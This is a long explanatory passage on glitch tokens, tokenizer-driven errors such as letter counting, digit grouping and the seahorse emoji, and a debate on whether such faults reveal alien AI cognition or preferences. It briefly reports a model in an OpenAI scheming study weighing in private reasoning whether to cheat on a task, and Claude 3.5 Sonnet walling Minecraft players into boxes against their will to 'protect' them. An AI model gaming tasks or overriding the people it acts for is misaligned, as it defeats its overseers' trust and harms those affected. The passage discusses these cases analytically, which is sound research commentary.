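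The original glitch tokens are mostly gone because developers have replaced the vocabulary that contained them. But later vocabularies have under-trained tokens of their own, and the open models of 2026 still can't reliably repeat every token in theirs.

### Preventing the fault

Under-trained tokens are easiest to deal with before training. Land and Bartolo recommend building the vocabulary from text that resembles the training data, and preparing both identically, including line endings. They also recommend converting every token to text and back to find unreachable ones, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, when the vocabulary is still easy to change. GPT-NeoX, which had matching datasets and only ten confirmed under-trained tokens, suggests that this advice works.

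Removing glitch tokens from a finished model is much harder. Tang and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B by deleting the merges that create them, so that the tokenizer would leave these strings in smaller pieces. This fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama and 41% in Qwen. But it also broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal tokens, and both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before.

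In Qwen, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also needs it to build "Infrastructure", which the model handles well. Without the merge for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, which the model fails to handle correctly.

### Repairing a finished model

Other methods leave the vocabulary unchanged and try to correct the model's response to a glitch token. Zhang and colleagues identify the MLP units that are active for more than 99% of normal tokens and those that are never active for normal tokens. When a glitch token appears, they boost the first group and damp the second. They report that this fixed an average of 50.06% of glitch tokens across five models.

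The adjustment is the same for every glitch token in a model, so it contains no information about which string to write. If the adjusted model repeats the string correctly, that information must have come from the token's own embedding. In those cases, the model had learned enough about the token to identify it, but abnormal activity in the layers was interfering. This would be surprising for a token that never occurred in training, but Zhang and colleagues' broad definition of glitch tokens includes many that probably did occur.

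The repair worked less well when they changed the layers closest to the output. In Llama 2, changing layers 19 to 28 out of 32 worked best.

The earlier figures from Tang and colleagues' comparison of four repairs covered only failures of repetition. With spelling and counting included, Zhang and colleagues' method fixed 24.6% of glitch tokens, about half the rate Zhang and colleagues reported. Neither figure is conclusive, because the two groups used different models and definitions, and Tang and colleagues were comparing the method with one of their own.

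| Method | What it changes | Average share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | activity in the later layers | 24.6% |
| GlitchEdit | the token's embedding, by mixing in those of normal neighbours | 58.4% |
| GlitchCleaner | a small set of extra weights, active only for listed tokens | 70.7% |
| GlitchPatch | the tokens that the model receives | 85.1% |

GlitchEdit outperforms GlitchProber, which again suggests that the fault lies in how the model reads the token. GlitchCleaner's results are weaker evidence of where the fault lies, because its extra weights are themselves trained and can add new information about a token instead of removing an obstacle.

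GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues' own method, replaces glitch tokens in the input. For each glitch token, it searches the vocabulary for suitable sequences of normal tokens, tests up to eight of the most promising with various prompts and stores the best one in a list. When the glitch token appears in a prompt, a small program swaps in the stored sequence. On average, this reduces the share of a vocabulary that fails at least one task from 14.9% to 2.3%. The program leaves normal tokens unchanged, so it avoids the damage that deleting merges caused.

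This method cannot fix some glitch tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens are single bytes or other short pieces that no combination of normal tokens can replace. Tokens with more possible replacements are easier to fix. The success rate was 85.4% for those with one to three replacements and 98.7% for those with more than 50.

The choice of replacement matters. Tang and colleagues fixed only 48% to 54% of the glitch tokens in three models by splitting each one into its individual characters or bytes, even with no limit on the length. The model is well trained on each of these small pieces, but it still has to recognise what they mean together, and its training data rarely contains ordinary words written one character at a time. A good replacement seems to divide the string into pieces that often appear in similar combinations in the training data.

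Part of GlitchPatch's success may have little to do with bad vectors. Splitting any word into shorter pieces exposes more of its spelling, which could help a model spell or count the letters of even a well-trained token. GlitchPatch also fixed most of the repetition failures, which is better evidence that bad vectors were the cause, because a model can copy a string without knowing its letters.

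## Oddities that come from tokenization without untrained tokens

Language models also make strange mistakes with tokens that appeared millions of times in training. Splitting text into tokens hides some of its structure, such as the letters inside a word, and a model can get that structure wrong even when its token vectors are well trained. These mistakes can look like glitch-token errors, but they have different causes and remedies.

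### Counting letters

The best-known example is counting the "r"s in "strawberry". GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers instead of letters. To answer correctly, it has to have learned that these pieces contain zero, one and two "r"s respectively, and then add the counts. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the number of "r"s in 7,790 words and found a significant failure rate.

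Models learn a lot about spelling from ordinary text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites one explanation of how. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps " dictionary" whole but splits " dictionaries" into " diction" and "aries". These share no tokens, so knowing how its tokens are spelled makes it easier for a model to relate the two words.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler skill, stating how many letters a word has, in eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. When the models answered directly, without examples or written reasoning, they were right for 97.7% of English words that form a single token but only 46.2% of those that take six or more. For example, Gemma4-31B's tokenizer splits "undeclared" into "unde", "cl" and "ared", and the model counted 11 letters in the word instead of 10.

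Hidden letters can't be the whole explanation, because a word like "terminal" has all eight of its letters hidden in one token, and the models got 43 of 44 such cases right. They had presumably learned the lengths of common words. Words of six or more tokens are also longer and rarer, which could make them harder regardless of tokenization.

A comparison with random strings of the same lengths is more informative. Tokenizers cut these strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English words. If models just did badly on unfamiliar text, the random strings should have been harder than the words. Larni and colleagues made 197 such comparisons across six tasks and found a clear difference in 25. The random strings were easier in 23 of those. This supports the idea that large pieces make the tasks harder, although most of the comparisons showed no clear difference.

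Counting is also hard in itself. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred, and only weakly on how the tokenizer split the word. Zheng and colleagues tested this more directly by changing how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's input was split. They asked the model to count the most common letter in each of 1,001 strings that are normally single tokens. Giving it one token per letter raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%, so it still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. The same splitting lowered its score on CUTE, a test of how well models understand the make-up of their tokens, from 68.0% to 52.7%. The model had little training on text in this form, which may have offset some of the benefit.

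*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly, but ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini could still get small variations wrong. Gemini failed when the word had an extra "r" and a distracting parenthesis. The paper shows these failures in a few hand-picked screenshots, which can't be used to estimate an error rate. It also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on this question. If they did, a correct answer is poor evidence that a model can count letters.

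A model that reasons in writing before it answers can get around the problem by spelling the word out, which gives each letter its own token. In tests by Larni and colleagues, models that reasoned first were right for 75% of the words with six or more tokens, compared with 46.2% for models that answered directly, though the two figures come from partly different sets of models. Reasoning doesn't always help. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B correctly told palindromes from non-palindromes 95.2% of the time when it answered directly and 88.6% when it reasoned first.

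The models did far worse when they had to keep track of letters across a long text. Larni and colleagues gave them documents of 200 to 500 words and asked for the text between two character positions, such as the 812th and the 830th. Given four examples, the best model was right 6.75% of the time. A one-line program can do this without error, but a model has to add up the lengths of hundreds of tokens.

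### Grouping digits

Tokenizers also split numbers, and where they split them can determine whether a model gets a sum right. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0", whereas people group digits from the right. The table shows what each method does to one of the sums that Zheng and colleagues used.

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
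|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 · 207 · 991 · 3 | 8 · 492 · 079 · 913 |
| Second number | 487 · 727 · 848 · 2 | 4 · 877 · 278 · 482 |
| Sum | 133 · 693 · 583 · 95 | 13 · 369 · 358 · 395 |

With grouping from the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it, plus or minus a carry. For example, 913 + 482 is 1,395, which gives 395 and a carry of 1. With grouping from the left, the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, so none of its groups line up with theirs. The second group, 693, contains digits from two pairs of groups.

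Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found this effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models did much better when commas in the numbers forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right. Their errors with the usual grouping followed regular patterns, which suggests that they were applying a consistent procedure to badly aligned groups rather than guessing. The models could also convert numbers from one grouping to the other, and recovered much of their accuracy when prompted to do this first.

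Zheng and colleagues changed how the text was split into tokens without changing the text itself. On 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 36.5% with its normal grouping of digits into tokens and 70.2% with the digits grouped from the right. The weights were the same both times, so the normal grouping was keeping the model from using a skill it already had.

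Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the 8-billion-parameter version is small, so the gap may be much narrower in 2026 models. Developers can also avoid the problem by designing the vocabulary differently. Singh and Strouse note that LLaMA and PaLM, earlier models from Meta and Google, use a separate token for every digit.

### Text cut where the tokenizer never cuts it

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. The toy vocabulary in the first section can build " hat" in five ways, from the single token " hat" to four separate characters, and the number of possible splits multiplies with each added word. The training data normally contains only one of them. If models broke down whenever their input looked unlike their training data, the other versions should be nearly unreadable to them.

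Zheng and colleagues tested this on three instruction-tuned models and 20 standard benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, reading and mathematics. They gave each model the same questions split into tokens in the normal way, split at random into smaller pieces, and split into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average.

| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
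|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The percentages overstate how well the weaker models did, because some of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests on which guessing earns points. On MMLU, which has four options per question, OLMo fell from 59.5% to 30.4% with single characters. It kept about half its score, but guessing alone would give 25%, so it lost most of its advantage over chance. Qwen fell only from 71.7% to 64.4% on the same test.

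Even with this correction, Qwen's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are brittle in general. The pieces were all familiar from other words, and the model could combine them in ways that rarely appeared in its training. An unused token is novel in a different way, because training never shaped its vector. This is also why GlitchPatch can repair a glitch token by replacing it with ordinary pieces.

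The tolerance has limits. Tang and colleagues found that deleting merges broke some normal tokens. Their tests require the exact form of a single string, whereas a model can answer most benchmark questions after misreading a word or two, because the rest of the question provides enough context.

Tuning greatly affects how a model responds to text cut up in unusual ways. Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 instructions cut into single characters, and both produced garbled text. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Yet the Llama base model could usually recognise words that had been cut up unusually. Asked to repeat such a word and correct any typos, it succeeded 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the tuned version. Neither version could tell an unusual cut from a real spelling mistake. Given one of each, they picked out the misspelling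 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

A likely reason is that typos also break words into unusual pieces, so in the training text such pieces usually came with misspellings. A base model then continues the text in the same style, including the mistakes, while a tuned model has learned to answer fluently however badly the user spells. Zheng and colleagues checked this by tuning a small Llama model with and without the markers that separate the user's message from the reply. With the markers, 79% of the words it wrote were on a list of common English words, compared with only 7% without them. Tuning made the replies more normal here, but among the GPT-3-era models, the tuned davinci-instruct-beta gave stranger replies to glitch tokens than the base models did.

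A prompt that ends partway through a token causes a different problem. Suppose a prompt to a base model ends with "She put on her ", including the final space. In the training text, the space before a word is nearly always part of that word's token, so " hat" is common and a lone space followed by "hat" is rare. The model may then give the obvious word a surprisingly low probability. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a serious failure that persists even in leading models. DeepSeek-V3's developers tried to reduce a version of it by randomly splitting some punctuation tokens during training.

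### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard list of characters that computers use, has no seahorse emoji. In 2025, users noticed that asking ChatGPT for one could produce a long reply in which it offered one wrong emoji after another and kept correcting itself. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* quotes the chatbot as writing "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all."

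Theia Vogel, whose analysis *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes, suggests two reasons why a model might write as if a seahorse emoji existed. She points out that many people also believe it exists, so the training text may contain their mistake. Or models and people may both reasonably guess that it exists because so many other sea animals have an emoji. Someone proposed a seahorse emoji to Unicode, but the proposal failed in 2018.

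A false belief explains why the model says yes, but not why it then writes a fish. To find out, Vogel looked at the model's intermediate layers with a technique called the logit lens. A model normally compares only its final vector with the unembeddings. The post that describes the technique, *interpreting GPT*, does the same with the vectors from earlier layers and finds that the resulting predictions often make intuitive sense. Reading the top-ranked tokens at each layer then shows how the answer develops.

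When asked whether there is a seahorse emoji, the model appears to build a vector that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation of what happens next that it credits to Brian Huang. To write anything, a model has to produce a final vector close to that thing's unembedding. This works for emoji that exist, but no unembedding matches a seahorse emoji, so the output step selects something nearby.

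For example, suppose the three numbers in each vector stand for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and the layers produce the final vector (1, 1, 2).

| Candidate | Unembedding | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| the word " seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| seahorse emoji, if there were one | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |

The missing emoji would have scored much higher than any other. Without it, the fish and the horse share the highest score, and either can appear. (Real vocabularies often build an emoji from several tokens, so the model may make this choice in steps.) The wrong emoji then becomes part of the model's input for the next token. In ordinary writing, a correction often follows an obvious mistake, so the model writes "no, wait" and then produces a wrong emoji again.

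The logit lens supports this account but can't prove it. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may not be what the model uses or goes on to write. The user's question already contains the words "seahorse emoji", so traces of both would probably appear in the layers anyway. A better test would be to alter the combined vector, for example by weakening its "horse" part, and see whether the model writes a different emoji.

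heise online found that two other chatbots, Gemini and Meta AI, answered without trouble that the emoji doesn't exist, and that both also had information about the blog post on the phenomenon. They may have looked up the answer or learned it from later training text, so we can't tell from their replies whether they would have avoided the mistake unaided.

Adding a token to the vocabulary would not have helped ChatGPT write a seahorse emoji. A model with a token for every byte can in principle write any Unicode character, but Unicode has no seahorse emoji. The error arises partly because the model has not fully learned which characters it can write. It learns which emoji exist only from text that people have written about them or with them, and people often misremember which ones exist. *Long time no sea* (2026) reports that many people are certain they remember a seahorse emoji and can describe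 its curled tail and the direction it faced. The post claims to have found a much older seahorse symbol, but none of the well-known emoji sets ever included one.

### Three kinds of oddity

Letter-counting and digit-grouping errors come from a limit on what the model perceives. The user's text contains the information, but the tokens don't carry it in a usable form. Splitting the text differently can restore the right answer, as it did for Llama's sums. The model never receives the letters of "strawberry", so it is like someone who hears the word spoken and has to remember how to spell it. A visual illusion is similar in some ways, but the comparison is less close. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal even to a viewer who has measured them, but the viewer's eyes receive both lines in full.

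A model can describe a seahorse but can't produce a seahorse emoji, because none exists, and splitting the question into different tokens would not help. People make a similar mistake when they say "fork" but mean "spoon". The wrong word is closely related to the right one, and like the model, they tend to notice and correct themselves. Their second attempt usually succeeds, though, because the word "spoon" exists. People who misremember there being a seahorse emoji are a closer comparison, but they can search their phone's keyboard before sending anything, while a model without such a tool finds out only by writing its answer.

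GPT-J never learned a meaning for unused tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", so it can neither describe the string nor reliably copy it. The nearest human parallel may be the blind spot, a small patch of each eye without light receptors. The brain fills the gap from its surroundings, much as ChatGPT put "person" in place of " Mechdragon" in a line of verse. Unlike the blind spot, which sends no signal, an unused token's embedding still feeds numbers into the model's layers, and those numbers may happen to resemble the ones for an unrelated word like "distribute". A human reader can also copy an unknown word letter by letter, which a model can't do when the word arrives as one meaningless token.

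Not all glitch tokens belong in this last group. GPT-3 could apparently read the token " gmaxwell" but not repeat it, which looks more like a limit on what the model could say. A model can still spell that name with smaller tokens, but no sequence of tokens produces a seahorse emoji.

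## The argument that glitch tokens reveal alien cognition

Some people who write about the dangers of AI think that a language model's fluent, human-sounding text hides a way of thinking quite unlike a person's, and that glitch tokens briefly expose it. Critics reply that a glitch token is a fault in the model's vocabulary with an ordinary explanation, and that we can learn little from it about how the model works the rest of the time.

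### The review of the discovery post

Rumbelow and Watkins's first post became eligible for LessWrong's yearly review of older posts at the end of 2024, and Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who works on learning theory, reviewed it. She accepts the ordinary explanation that the tokens were rare or absent in the training data, so the model mapped them to more or less random features. She thinks this makes them a good demonstration of how alien a model can seem out of distribution (on inputs unlike those it was trained on). People who chat with a model normally easily start to think of it as human-like, but she writes that "the mask slips" when the model is given a glitch token.

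Kosoy supports this by arguing that a person who sees an unfamiliar written symbol does not respond with a hyphenated outburst about madness, as davinci-instruct-beta did with " petertodd". She admits that the comparison may be unfair, because a person can break a symbol down into lines and shapes, while a token has no parts that the model can see. So she also considers people who were born deaf or blind and later gained hearing or sight. As far as she knows, they did not start saying things like "You are a banana".

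She also expects readers to find the behaviour unsurprising once they know the mechanism. She suspects this is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable only after it has happened, and asks what else could happen that would look bizarre beforehand and obvious afterwards.

Kosoy connects this to mesa-optimizers, trained models that have learned to pursue a goal, possibly one their developers didn't intend. Optimists about AI sometimes dismiss mesa-optimizers as science fiction, but glitch tokens seemed like science fiction too. One reader warned the discoverers that they might be characters in an SCP story, a kind of online horror fiction written as dry reports on dangerous anomalies. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who rejects an idea just because it sounds strange, but it gives no reason to believe any particular strange idea.

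### The book and its online resources

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which they argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would wipe out humanity. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they write that AIs "appear to be psychologically alien" and list examples. Conversations between several language models can turn into gibberish. GPT-5 writes bad prose that other models judge delightful. Chatbots have claimed to feel hunger pangs or to have gone on holiday with an ex-wife. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing Minecraft, repeatedly walled other players into a small box to "protect" them.

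That page mentions glitch tokens only after the list, in a line referring readers to a discussion of SolidGoldMagikarp on pages 69–70 of the book's US edition. A companion page, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, doesn't mention them. Glitch tokens are thus one of many examples in these resources, and the case for alien minds doesn't depend on them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe modern AIs as "grown, rather than crafted". Developers write the program that trains a model, but training determines the model's billions of internal numbers, so nobody designed the steps that lead to a particular answer or can simply look them up.

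Glitch tokens fit this description only in part, because people do craft the vocabulary. A short program builds it by counting pairs, and anyone with the finished list can read it. The vocabulary supplied the bad input, which the grown part of the system then turned into "distribute".

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model trained on human writing can learn to predict many different people without becoming like any of them. The companion page gives the example of an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She doesn't have to get drunk to do this, and her predictions would get worse if she did. Yudkowsky and Soares call the model's human-like behaviour a mask, and say that what lies behind it is unknown and not very human-like.

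If they are right, "the mask slips" is a misleading description of what glitch tokens do. Davinci-instruct-beta answered a request to repeat "MpServer" with "We are not amused", a line traditionally attributed to Queen Victoria. Its appeals to security sound like notices on websites, and "You're a jerk" is an ordinary insult. If human-sounding text is a mask, these replies are part of it and don't show what lies behind it. Critics are therefore right that the strange completions are made of human phrases, but this doesn't show that the model thinks like a human, because a model could produce human phrases without thinking like one.

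A later experiment suggests that strange wording can appear without a strange token. A researcher who had been feeding artificial embeddings to a GPT model and asking it to define them ran the same kind of prompt with nothing between the quotation marks. The model wrote, "A person who is a member of a group." Someone with access to the base version of GPT-4 reported the same result. The researcher concluded that the phenomenon was stranger and more widespread than it had seemed. A simpler interpretation is that the model writes a generic definition because the prompt calls for one, even when there is nothing to define. The experiment tested only definitions, so it doesn't settle where the insults came from.

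### What "alien" has to mean

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies instead of evidence. Their complaint is justified if "alien" only means "not human". A language model isn't human whatever it writes, so no experiment could count against the claim that it is alien.

LessWrong users have discussed how much our language models would have in common with one that aliens had trained on their own writing. One user argued that they would share nearly everything. For example, both would write a whole file of code in one go without getting tired, and both would start each session with no memory except their notes. Another replied that much of what a model learns depends on its training text, so a model trained on Klingon text, unlike one trained on English, couldn't predict how a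 human would respond to a moral dilemma.

Human and Klingon developers would both get glitch tokens if they built a model's vocabulary from one collection of text and trained the model on another, because some tokens would go unused in training. Glitch tokens are therefore evidence about how a model is built, and they reveal little about whether the concepts it learns from human text are human-like.

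One way to test the claim is to have two forecasters predict how a model will respond to new prompts. One treats the model as a very well-read person. The other considers only how the tokenizer splits the prompt and how well training shaped each token's vectors. To the extent that the second forecaster's predictions are more accurate, the model's processing is alien on that kind of prompt.

The technical forecaster is clearly better at predicting which strings cause trouble. Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by their vectors, and this ranking identified most of the ones that caused problems in OLMo v1.7. Knowing how people read would not have helped find them.

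The psychological forecaster better predicts some of the replies. A person asked to repeat a word they didn't hear may well say "I can't hear you", which is what davinci-instruct-beta wrote. Neither forecaster would have predicted "distribute" or " newcom".

### Do models process text unlike people?

The argument that glitch tokens reveal alien cognition starts from the fact that a person reads letters while a model receives tokens. If training never shaped a token's vector, the model has no smaller parts to use instead.

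One reader's experiment shows how much depends on the exact spelling. The reader wrote "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a capital "K" and asked a model what would have happened if Paul Revere had shouted "One if by land, two if by SolidGoldMagiKarp". The model replied that this would have added an element of fantasy or humour to the event. The two spellings look almost the same to a person, but the capital letter stops the tokenizer from matching the single token, so the model receives ordinary pieces that it can process.

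Critics can reply that this is only an input defect. Tang and colleagues' repair showed that models can handle most of these strings once they receive them as ordinary tokens. Colour-blind people can't see the number in a test pattern, but we don't conclude from this that their minds are alien.

This objection limits the conclusion to how models perceive text, but doesn't refute it. A system's perception affects what it can learn and which mistakes it makes. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) open *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, their study of a counting task, by comparing language models with animals. They note that bats use echolocation and migratory birds sense magnetic fields because these abilities are useful where they live, then ask what a system sees when its world is made of text. The comparison treats a model's perception as different from ours but open to ordinary scientific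 study, which is a much milder claim than that its whole psychology is alien.

Another objection is that any system, including a person, fails on an input it was never given. One commenter under Rumbelow and Watkins's first post compared an unused token to an extra eye facing the inside of the skull, inactive until researchers shone a bright light on it. This is closer to the model's situation than Kosoy's example of people who gain sight late. At first, these people often can't recognise by sight an object they know well by touch. But they know they are seeing something new, and they can say so, move around or touch the object. GPT-3 had to answer a written request and had no other way to find out what the string was.

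Kosoy's comparison also relies on the most striking replies. ChatGPT, for example, usually just stalled when asked to repeat one of the weird tokens.

People also fill gaps without noticing. If a cough replaces one sound in a recorded sentence, listeners often hear the complete word and can't say which sound was missing. But a listener who mishears a word normally hears one that sounds similar or makes sense in context, whereas an error like "distribute" isn't limited by sound or context.

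Models therefore process text differently from people, in the sense that their errors depend on how the text is split into tokens and how often each token appeared in training, neither of which applies to a human reader. Miscounting the letters in a common word is better evidence of this difference than glitch tokens are, because the model has seen the word many times, so missing training can't explain the error.

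### How far fluent output can be trusted

People naturally judge an unfamiliar system by talking to it. Glitch tokens show that a model can answer hundreds of questions well and still fail on the next one. ChatGPT's fluent answers to ordinary questions gave no sign that it would misread " SolidGoldMagikarp". When it did misread the token, it responded with an equally fluent and correct definition of a different word, "disperse".

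If a tester draws n prompts at random and the model answers them all well, the tester can be 95% confident that the model's true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 prompts without a failure, that limit is 0.03%. But it only holds for prompts drawn in the same way. " SolidGoldMagikarp" doesn't occur in OpenWebText, so a tester who took prompts from that kind of text would be unlikely ever to encounter it.

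Testing random tokens would work better, but a small test could still miss the fault. If one token in 380 is truly weird, the chance that 100 random tokens include none of them is

(1 − 1/380)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.77.

With 1,000 tokens, the chance falls to about 7%. The fault was easy to find by searching the vocabulary, but not by chatting with the model.

Joe Carlsmith (2025), who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, criticised the book's argument in a December 2025 talk. He grants that AIs will plausibly behave strangely on some out-of-distribution inputs, but argues that it doesn't follow that they will do so on the inputs that matter, or in a way that causes a catastrophe. He compares them to image classifiers. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, although a person would still see a gorilla. Yet classifiers do decently on many kinds of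 new pictures, and that may be enough for many purposes.

The evidence on tokens partly supports him. Qwen's good performance on normal text was a reasonable guide to its performance when Zheng and colleagues split the text into familiar tokens in unusual ways. Fluent output is therefore some evidence of how a model will handle new combinations of well-trained tokens, but almost none of how it will handle a token that was never trained. Users can't tell from the text on the screen which kind of input they have typed.

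A commenter on the discovery post proposed an experiment to test how far a model's competence extends. A researcher would shift the embedding of an ordinary token in various directions and ask the model to repeat the token each time. The model might still succeed after quite large changes, or only when the embedding stays close to the original. The same test on glitch tokens would show whether the space around them is different.

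Whether rare inputs matter also depends on who or what chooses them. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that future AIs may search through many options, making them more likely to hit cases where learned behaviour breaks down. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry about how models generalise, but doubted that it would undermine every kind of safe behaviour. Glitch tokens illustrate the concern, because GPT-2's vocabulary had been in use since 2019 and few people noticed the faulty entries until Rumbelow and Watkins went through the entire list in early 2023.

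### Should we expect more surprises?

Kosoy's question about what else might happen implies that models will surprise us again in ways we will later find easy to explain. The argument is that nobody foresaw the glitch-token replies, although the facts needed to explain them were available, and that models have many other properties nobody has examined.

The first premise is only partly true. The Redwood Research employee who explored GPT-2's weights in December 2021 seems to have guessed the cause. According to a comment linking to that work, the odd tokens may have been common in the text used to build the tokenizer but not in the training text. But the same researcher tried one of the strings in GPT-3 and saw nothing unusual. So someone could roughly understand the mechanism and still not foresee what the model would write.

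Guesses from early 2023 also suggest that the outcome wasn't obvious. Rumbelow and Watkins at first wrongly thought that the strings had the shortest embeddings in the vocabulary, and a commenter bet that they would have very long ones. Even now, the mechanism explains why a model fails to repeat the string much better than it explains the particular insult or the frequent appearance of " newcom". People who call the behaviour unsurprising in hindsight are usually thinking only of the failure to repeat.

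Carlsmith objects to counting only the surprises, and he accuses some people of wanting to learn from failures but not from successes. In 2023 the Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, behaved so strangely that many people became more worried about AI. He argues that if Sydney was evidence that alignment is hard, then the later chatbots that did not behave like Sydney are evidence in the other direction.

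Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer. Developers train their models to behave well in typical situations, so a model would behave well in them whether it was reliable throughout or strange underneath. We therefore have to look at edge cases to tell which kind we have.

An example with invented numbers shows how both points can be right. Suppose you consider a model equally likely to be strange or reliable. In an edge-case test, a strange model produces a surprise 60% of the time and a reliable one 20% of the time. One surprise makes the odds 3 to 1 that the model is strange. Each edge-case test without a surprise then halves those odds, because that result has a 40% chance with a strange model and an 80% chance with a reliable one. After two such tests, the odds are 3 to 4, so the model is slightly more likely to be reliable than strange. An ordinary conversation that would go well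 99.9% of the time with either kind of model leaves the odds unchanged.

So a model's successes are evidence against its being strange when they come on tests that a strange model would often fail. The record on glitch tokens is mixed. The Claude 3 models passed Land and Bartolo's tests, but all the open models had some under-trained tokens. People also share bizarre replies far more readily than normal ones, so the published examples make surprises look more common than they are.

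More surprises have followed. In 2025, ChatGPT's long, self-correcting search for a seahorse emoji was about as odd as any documented glitch-token behavior. Carlsmith gives another example from an OpenAI paper on scheming, in which a model considered in its private reasoning whether to cheat on a task and kept repeating phrases such as "they parted illusions" and "disclaim marinade". He says this could reasonably give the impression of an alien mind, but that it is unclear how to interpret it.

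This case may also be less alien than it looks. In *faul sname's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, one participant points out that people can often more or less follow what the phrase "disclaim illusions of" means, while the most repetitive passages are harder to interpret. Another suggests that the work on the real "glitch tokens" may start here. A third tried some experiments and was not convinced that the effect was as described.

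Some LessWrong users think such odd words are a side effect that better training could remove. Others object that a problem can be fixable and still happen. The same objection applies to glitch tokens. Developers can avoid most of them by matching the text used for the vocabulary to the training text, but this doesn't prevent other kinds of faults.

The prediction that there will be more surprises is therefore well supported, but it doesn't cover how harmful they will be. Glitch tokens astonished people but had little effect on models' scores on standard benchmarks. Other surprises could be just as strange and much more harmful, or harmful without seeming strange. To test the prediction properly, someone would have to specify in advance what counts as a surprise and examine new models by a fixed procedure, instead of relying on the oddest screenshots that people share.

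## Whether refusals and dark themes around a token show a preference

Some early readers thought models were deliberately avoiding certain strings. After one user got ChatGPT to write " Skydragon", a commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's first post replied that they had tricked it into writing a few others. The commenter concluded that ChatGPT could produce these tokens but would go to "great lengths", including insults and appeals to security, to avoid them.

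Another user told davinci-instruct-beta to ask " petertodd" what " petertodd" would prefer, and to spell out the answer in capitals. The model wrote, "I WOULD PREFER THAT YOU STOP ASKING ME QUESTIONS." This looks like a direct statement of a preference, but the prompt asked for one, so the model would probably have written one whether or not it had any preferences.

### What would count as a preference

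A preference is a disposition to bring about one outcome rather than another. It stays the same when the choice is reworded, and it persists even when acting on it means giving something up. This definition suggests three tests, two of which researchers have used on language models.

One test of a preference is whether the model makes the same choice across different wordings and runs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred. Larger models were more consistent. For example, they were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But consistency alone is weak evidence of a preference, because a defect can also cause it, as when a calculator with a broken 7 key fails every time someone tries to enter a 7.

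A second test is whether the model reaches the same outcome by different means. William James made this point in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings separated from a magnet by a card press against the card and stay there, while Romeo finds a way around a wall that separates him from Juliet.

The third test is whether the model will give something up to avoid the token. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told models to score as many points as possible in a simple game. In some versions, the prompt said that the highest-scoring option would also cause the model pain. Several models gave up points once the described pain was severe enough. The pain existed only in the prompt, so this doesn't show that the models disliked anything, but the same design could measure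 how many points a model would give up to avoid a token.

### Testing the refusal to repeat

Davinci-instruct-beta's replies to glitch tokens were far from consistent, since they changed with the wording and sometimes between runs of the same prompt.

Someone who thinks the model is avoiding the token could answer that the result stayed the same. The model made excuses, insulted the user or wrote another word, but it didn't write the string. This looks a little like pursuing a goal by different means, as Romeo does when he tries different ways around the wall. But a student who doesn't know an answer also gives many different wrong ones. To tell avoidance from inability, we can make the task easier and see whether the model still fails.

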